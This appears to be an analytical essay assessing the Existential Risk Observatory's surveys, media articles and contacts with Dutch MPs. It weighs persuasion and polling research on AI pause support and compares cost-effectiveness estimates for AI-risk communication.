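
The Observatory says that about half of the effect lasts, and Barten has used a "persistent conversion rate" of 22% to estimate how many people its articles have converted. But neither study followed up with its participants, so the estimate that half of the effect lasts comes from other research. In January 2022, before the Observatory's first study, *Existential Risk Observatory results and 2022 targets* stated that 15–20% of readers change their opinion after an opinion article and that about half of these changes last.

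Those numbers match the results in *The Long-lasting Effects of Newspaper Op-Eds on Public Opinion* (Coppock, Ekins and Kirby, 2018). The researchers randomly gave 3,571 Americans one of five opinion articles or nothing, and asked for their views immediately, after 10 days and after 30 days. The NZ Herald reported that 50% of the control group agreed with the writer of a given article, compared with 65% to 70% of those who had just read it. The gap had shrunk by about half after 10 days and then changed little.

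This is a much stronger design than the Observatory's, and it shows that newspaper articles can change opinions for at least a month. But the five articles argued for libertarian positions on familiar subjects such as taxes, railways and health care for veterans, and none was about AI. Coppock and colleagues also measured whether people agreed with a position, while the Observatory measures whether a danger comes to mind. An article's effect on what comes to mind may fade sooner than its effect on opinions.

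Halving the conversion rate may also overstate the lasting effect, because the Observatory's rate includes people who would have given that answer anyway. Coppock and colleagues halved the difference between readers and a control group, which excludes those people. The lasting effect could be well below 22%, and only a repeat survey of the same people could show how far below.

Coppock and colleagues ran a second experiment on 2,181 journalists, legislative staff, academics and other professionals, the sort of people the Observatory hopes to reach through its debates. According to *Errata on Coppock, Ekins and Kirby (2018)*, articles shifted these professionals' views by an average of 0.28 standard deviations, compared with 0.52 for the general public.

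All these experiments also showed the article to people who had agreed to take part, whereas a newspaper reader can skip it. Coppock and colleagues describe an earlier comparison by Jerit and others, who found large effects on some attitudes in a laboratory but only one significant change among 17 measures when they studied newspapers in ordinary life. Multiplying a conversion rate by a newspaper's circulation therefore overstates how many people an article reaches and persuades.

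### Support for a pause

The April 2023 study also asked whether AI laboratories should stop training systems more capable than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. Participants could answer yes, no or maybe. A further question asked whether the US government should impose the pause if the laboratories did not act quickly. The Existential Risk Observatory's *Unveiling the American Public Opinion on AI Moratorium* gives these averages:

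| Question | Yes, before | Yes, after | Yes or maybe, before | Yes or maybe, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratories should pause | 24% | 39% | 61% | 73% |
| Government should impose a pause | 22% | 35% | 56% | 69% |

The Observatory emphasised the larger numbers, which include everyone who answered "maybe". In its list of polls, PauseAI credits the Observatory with finding that American support for a government-mandated pause rose from 56% to 66%. The 56% matches the combined share who answered "yes" or "maybe" in April 2023, when only 22% answered "yes". The 66% probably combines them too. If so, it is not evidence that two-thirds of Americans want a pause.

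In the same month, Rethink Priorities found firmer support in a larger poll of 2,444 American adults. After weighting the results to match the population, it estimated that 51% supported a pause on certain kinds of AI research. Its question included a short account of the opinions on both sides. Many of the people who chose "maybe" in the Observatory's survey might have leaned towards yes if they had been made to decide.

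The polls fit poorly with Barten's view that low awareness is a major obstacle to regulation. In April 2023 about half of Americans supported a pause, while only 12% of the Observatory's participants named AI as a likely cause of extinction. Before reading anything, 22% of those participants wanted the government to impose a pause, so at least one in ten wanted it without having named AI. Barten acknowledges that even some unaware people support far-reaching regulation.

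Fear of extinction may still strengthen support. In Johanna's experiment, the frightening article increased support for a pause the most. But support for regulation in general seemed to depend even more on believing that regulation would work than on fear. This suggests that articles explaining a workable treaty would be more effective than articles that only describe the danger.

Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, are more sceptical of warnings about extinction. They tested messages about AI on 1,063 people and found that existential risk was the worst-performing theme. They argue that people avoid thinking about death and struggle to connect so large a danger to their own lives. One of the paper's four authors works at the Centre for Future Generations, the think tank that appears to have funded the Observatory. Their result is compatible with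 the Observatory's surveys, since an article can make people think of AI when asked about extinction without making them want to act.

Another common criticism, that talk of extinction draws attention away from problems such as biased algorithms, has less support. Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested it in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* and found no such effect. Their study is better evidence than the founders' look at social media in 2021.

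## Influence on Dutch and EU debate

In 2025 Barten combined the survey results with readership figures to estimate the effect of the Observatory's media work. Using an average lasting conversion rate of 22%, he estimated that it had converted around 1.8 million people, and he calculated that it had produced 254 minutes of attention per dollar. He was replying to *How cost-effective are AI safety YouTubers?* by Chen and Abramovitch (2025), which ranks video channels by viewing time per dollar.

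### The 1.8 million

At a conversion rate of 22%, 1.8 million conversions require about 8.2 million readers. Barten acknowledged that his readership figures may be too high because they come mostly from circulation, which includes people who never turn to the page. If only a tenth of the 8.2 million read the items, the Observatory converted about 180,000 people. Someone who read three of its articles may also count as three readers.

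The Observatory's surveys could not confirm even the higher number. If all 1.8 million people were American, they would make up about 0.7% of the country's adults, which is less than the surveys' margin of error of three to five percentage points.

The estimate of 254 minutes per dollar depends on the same readership figures. Barten allowed 57 seconds for a short article and 123 seconds for a long one, so 8.2 million readers would have spent between 7.8 and 16.8 million minutes reading. Dividing by 254 gives an implied total cost of $31,000 to $66,000. At the prices Barten quoted in 2024, the four TIME articles and 20 supporting items would have cost about $70,000, so he may have understated the cost as well as overstated the readership.

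Chen and Abramovitch give several yardsticks for comparison:

| Way of buying attention | Minutes per dollar |
|---|---|
| Good YouTube channels on AI safety | 150–300, adjusted for quality |
| The Observatory, by Barten's estimate | 254, unadjusted |
| The Observatory, if a tenth as many people read the items | 25, unadjusted |
| A Super Bowl advertisement | 24, adjusted for audience |
| Paying people the average world wage to watch | 10, unadjusted |
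| Paying YouTube to promote existing videos | 8, unadjusted |

The adjustment multiplies viewing time by three scores: how influential the audience is, how clearly the message comes across, and how closely it matches the evaluator's own values. A random person from anywhere in the world scores 1 for influence, and Abramovitch suggested that the average American might deserve about 7 on income alone. The result depends heavily on the evaluator's judgement. For example, if TIME's readers scored 7 for influence and its articles scored 0.4 for clarity, the Observatory's figure would nearly triple.

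Estimates of this kind are often off by a factor of ten. When the video maker Michael Trazzi entered his own viewing data and costs, his TikTok score rose from 18 to 389, though Abramovitch disputed the costs. Robert Miles calculated that the ranking had understated his cost-effectiveness by a factor of at least 12. Chen and Abramovitch answered several creators at length, but no reply to Barten has been found.

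*Rethinking the impact of AI safety videos*, a response to the ranking, raises the more basic objection that viewing time poorly predicts whether people go on to act. The objection also applies to the Observatory, because its founders hoped that awareness would lead to careers, funding and laws.

### Contacts with the Dutch parliament

So far, no documented evidence has come to light that the Observatory influenced Dutch or EU debate, such as a motion crediting it. MPs have appeared at its events, and there have been motions on the same subject, but those motions have no known link to the Observatory.

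The clearest case of participation is the Observatory's first debate, held in Amsterdam in 2023. The Observatory's *Organizing a debate with experts and MPs* reports that the event filled a 320-seat hall. Stuart Russell spoke by video link, and two MPs joined the panel: Queeny Rajkowski of the VVD, then the largest governing party, and Lammert van Raan of the Party for the Animals. The event cost less than €2,000 and took roughly four weeks of full-time work by two senior team members.

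Both MPs asked for a follow-up meeting, and one proposed discussing "what politics should do". The organisers found them open to the subject but warned that for an MP it was "just one of fifty issues". The organisers had deliberately invited no sceptics, so the MPs were reacting to one side of the argument. It is unclear whether the follow-up meeting took place.

Parliament had called for more research on AI alignment before that evening, in a motion proposed on 28 March 2023 by Hind Dekker-Abdulaziz, an MP for the liberal party D66. *Motie van het lid Dekker-Abdulaziz* (2023) cites an earlier warning from the WRR, the government's scientific advisory council. Its stated reason is that AI should fit society's norms and values, a much broader concern than extinction.

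Dekker-Abdulaziz later sat on the panel at the Observatory's second Amsterdam evening. Parliament had already accepted the motion unanimously, according to the venue's announcement (Pakhuis de Zwijger, *AI existential risk and what to do about it*), so the MP's interest came before the appearance. The Observatory may have had some private influence, since it had met several MPs and their assistants before its first debate, but it does not claim credit for the motion in its account of that debate.

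Rajkowski's record is similar. In March 2023, before joining the panel, Rajkowski (2023) asked the cabinet to list the harm that AI might do to Dutch society. Rajkowski returned to the subject in parliamentary questions in June 2024, but these were about a letter in which OpenAI employees called their company reckless (Rajkowski and Beljaarts, 2024). The evening in Amsterdam may have made Rajkowski more alert to such news, but there is no evidence that it did.

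Two later documents are closer to the Observatory's concerns. *Motie van het lid Six Dijkstra c.s.* (2024) gives the risk of people losing control of advanced autonomous systems as one reason to study the effects of AI. In *Initiatiefnota van het lid Dassen over kunstmatige intelligentie* (2026), the Volt MP Laurens Dassen calls for a non-proliferation treaty for AI, modelled on the one for nuclear weapons. He also asks the cabinet to urge public and private investors to talk to scientists and companies such as ASML about building verification into AI chips.

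These ideas resemble the Observatory's proposed treaty and its work on enforcement. But PauseAI also campaigns for a treaty, and there is no known link between the Observatory and either MP, so the resemblance in both documents counts as coincidence.

Dassen's figures also suggest that nobody has had much success making AI a priority in The Hague. By his count, MPs proposed three motions on AI in 2022 and have recently averaged about 25 a year, roughly half a percent of all motions. Forty of the AI motions were mainly about opportunities and 29 expressed concern, but only eight of those asked for regulation. Over the same period, MPs proposed 916 motions on asylum.

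Two web searches and one news search found no parliamentary paper that names the Observatory or Barten. These searches were too limited to rule one out, and a private briefing might leave no public record.

The Observatory has no list of political supporters comparable to that of ControlAI, a group that lobbies politicians about superintelligence. In Britain, ControlAI began briefing parliamentarians in September 2024 and asking them to support a public statement on extinction risk. More than 100 had done so by February 2026, according to ControlAI's *What we learned from briefing 140 lawmakers* (2026). Outsiders can count the names, though some signatories may have agreed with the statement before being briefed, and signing it does not change the law.

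### Press coverage and Brussels

The Observatory has both written for the Dutch press and been criticised in it. Barten says *NRC*, a leading daily, has published its articles. One journalist at the first debate told the organisers that existential risk from AI "is now suddenly a thing", and another interviewed Russell afterwards for a possible newspaper article.

The weekly *De Groene Amsterdammer* was much more critical. In November 2023, it published van Heezik's *Losgeslagen superintelligentie*, which placed the Observatory in a network of think tanks and lobby groups funded by technology billionaires. The article named Barten and Tallinn, although it called Tallinn Finnish and a co-founder of the Observatory. This coverage shows that the Observatory was part of the Dutch debate, but not that it changed anyone's mind.

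Van Heezik also questioned the motive, though without alleging a conspiracy. Tallinn owned part of Anthropic, an AI company that markets itself on safety, and could profit if the public came to care more about safety. This commercial explanation is less convincing in the Observatory's case, because the treaty it proposes could stop Anthropic's training runs along with everyone else's.

The same article reports that Joep Meindertsma, the founder of PauseAI, helped start a petition in June 2023 asking politicians to take control of AI. His first draft emphasised extinction more, but he expected that to put off signatories, so the final version focused on bias, disinformation and privacy. Two Dutch digital-rights organisations still refused to sign because the petition mentioned existential risk at all.

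The known activity in Brussels was by other organisations. Mark Brakel, who sat on both Amsterdam panels, had worked on the EU's AI Act for the Future of Life Institute, and PauseAI held the protest there. The Observatory's influence in Brussels is unknown. The searches found no evidence connecting it to the AI Act, but they did not cover EU documents, Brussels media or the archives of *NRC*, *de Volkskrant*, *Trouw*, *Het Financieele Dagblad* and the broadcaster NOS.

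EU policy has moved away from what the Observatory wants. Dassen notes that in May 2026 the EU agreed to weaken the AI Act again, delaying rules on high-risk uses by a year.

### Other reasons for concern

Even a clear rise in concern would be hard to credit to the Observatory, because so much else happened at the same time. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, just before the first survey. The Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling for a pause on 22 March 2023, six days before Dekker-Abdulaziz proposed the alignment motion. On 30 May, prominent scientists and company heads signed a one-sentence statement comparing the risk of extinction from AI to the risks of pandemics and nuclear war. The British prime minister quoted the statement that October.

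Barten has said that almost all media reported the two statements. An opinion article by a small foundation had to compete with that coverage, although the statements may also have made editors more willing to print one.

### Whether Amsterdam is the right place

Michael Dickens, a private donor, reviewed 28 organisations in November 2024 and put the Observatory in the group he would fund if he had more money, just below his five top candidates. He thought a donation would make a difference because the Observatory was small and short of funds. His main reservation was that a Dutch organisation would probably have little influence on policy in the United States, which he considered by far the most important country for AI policy, followed by China. The TIME articles could still reach American readers, but he thought a US-based group would achieve more.

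Dickens worked from public information and did not ask the organisations to check his conclusions, so his review is more a judgement about strategy than a test of results. It also doesn't mention that Dutch policy matters partly because ASML is Dutch, so any treaty controlling the supply of new AI chips would need the Dutch government's help. This is a good argument for work in The Hague, but it supports persuading a few ministers and officials more than informing newspaper readers.

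### Extinction or nearer harms

Trippenbach and colleagues accept that AI could cause extinction and want policies to prevent it, but they question the use of extinction warnings as a public message. They argue that three years of prominent warnings have not produced a lasting public movement. Online searches for "AI extinction" stayed extremely low even after the open letters. Searches for "AI regulation" were near zero until August 2025, when the press reported on suicides linked to chatbots.

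Trippenbach and colleagues blame people's reluctance to think about death and their poor intuitive grasp of exponential growth, which makes rapid self-improvement by AI seem unrealistic. They would start with harms people can picture happening to their own families. For example, public anger about chatbots and children could lead to compulsory safety tests, independent audits and liability rules, which governments could later use against catastrophic risks.

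Their message test compared 18 messages, three on each of six themes. Each participant answered 15 questions, choosing the most and least compelling of four messages each time. Jobs and children ranked highest. Existential risk ranked last or second to last for most groups, and fourth among people aged 18 to 24.

This method ranks messages against one another, so it cannot show whether the extinction messages had no effect or a smaller one. Nobody checked whether participants later signed a petition or contacted a politician. Trippenbach and colleagues acknowledge that they tested few messages and inferred the psychological explanations from research on other subjects. They also acknowledge that campaigns about nearer harms could result in symbolic measures, such as age limits for chatbots.

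That last risk matters most for the Observatory. A retraining fund may satisfy someone worried about work, but it would do nothing to stop a dangerous training run. Dassen's proposals are one small example of the two concerns appearing together, since they include both a tax on companies that replace workers with AI and the non-proliferation treaty.

The name of the Observatory's past funder, ICFG, does not appear on the Centre for Future Generations' page about the paper by Trippenbach and colleagues, so the Centre's link to ICFG remains unconfirmed.

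Barten replied to the YouTube ranking by arguing that campaigners should divide their money among the best social media, the best traditional media and direct lobbying rather than bet on a single method. This is sensible when nobody can measure the effects well, but an unpersuasive message could still fail in every channel.

Roel Dobbe, a computer scientist at Delft University of Technology, made a different complaint, telling van Heezik that talk of extinction distracts from existing risks and helps technology companies avoid regulation. Experiments by Hoes and Gilardi contradict the claim about distraction, at least for ordinary readers. *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, from the University of Zurich, describes three online experiments with more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants saw headlines about catastrophe, while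 others read about present harms or AI's benefits.

The catastrophic headlines increased fear of catastrophe, but participants remained more worried about present problems such as biased decisions and job losses, which gives some support to Trippenbach and colleagues. The study did not test Dobbe's claim about companies and governments. A minister could still use a distant danger as an excuse to postpone rules, even if voters also care about present dangers.

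### The tipping point

Barten has suggested that awareness of AI risk might reach a tipping point between 10% and 25%, citing literature from other fields. He did not name the studies, but both ends of the range match well-known results.

The lower figure matches a 2011 computer simulation by Jierui Xie and colleagues. Simulated people adopted opinions from one another in random encounters, except for a committed minority who never changed their minds. Once that minority exceeded about 10%, the rest quickly adopted its opinion. The higher figure matches a 2018 experiment by Damon Centola and colleagues, in which small online groups earned money by agreeing on a name for a face in a photograph. Some members worked for the researchers and pushed a different name. The group switched to that name once these members made up about a quarter of the group.

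Both studies are about committed people who keep pushing one alternative, not about awareness. Centola's participants also lost money if they failed to match their partners. By contrast, someone who lists AI third in a paid survey may never mention it to anyone, and their neighbours face no penalty for disagreeing.

The American figures are inconclusive. Awareness barely rose in the year after it passed 10%, so there was no tipping point at the lower threshold. The jump in 2026 began at 24%, which is consistent with a threshold near 25%, but Barten's own explanation of faster AI progress and heavy news coverage fits equally well.
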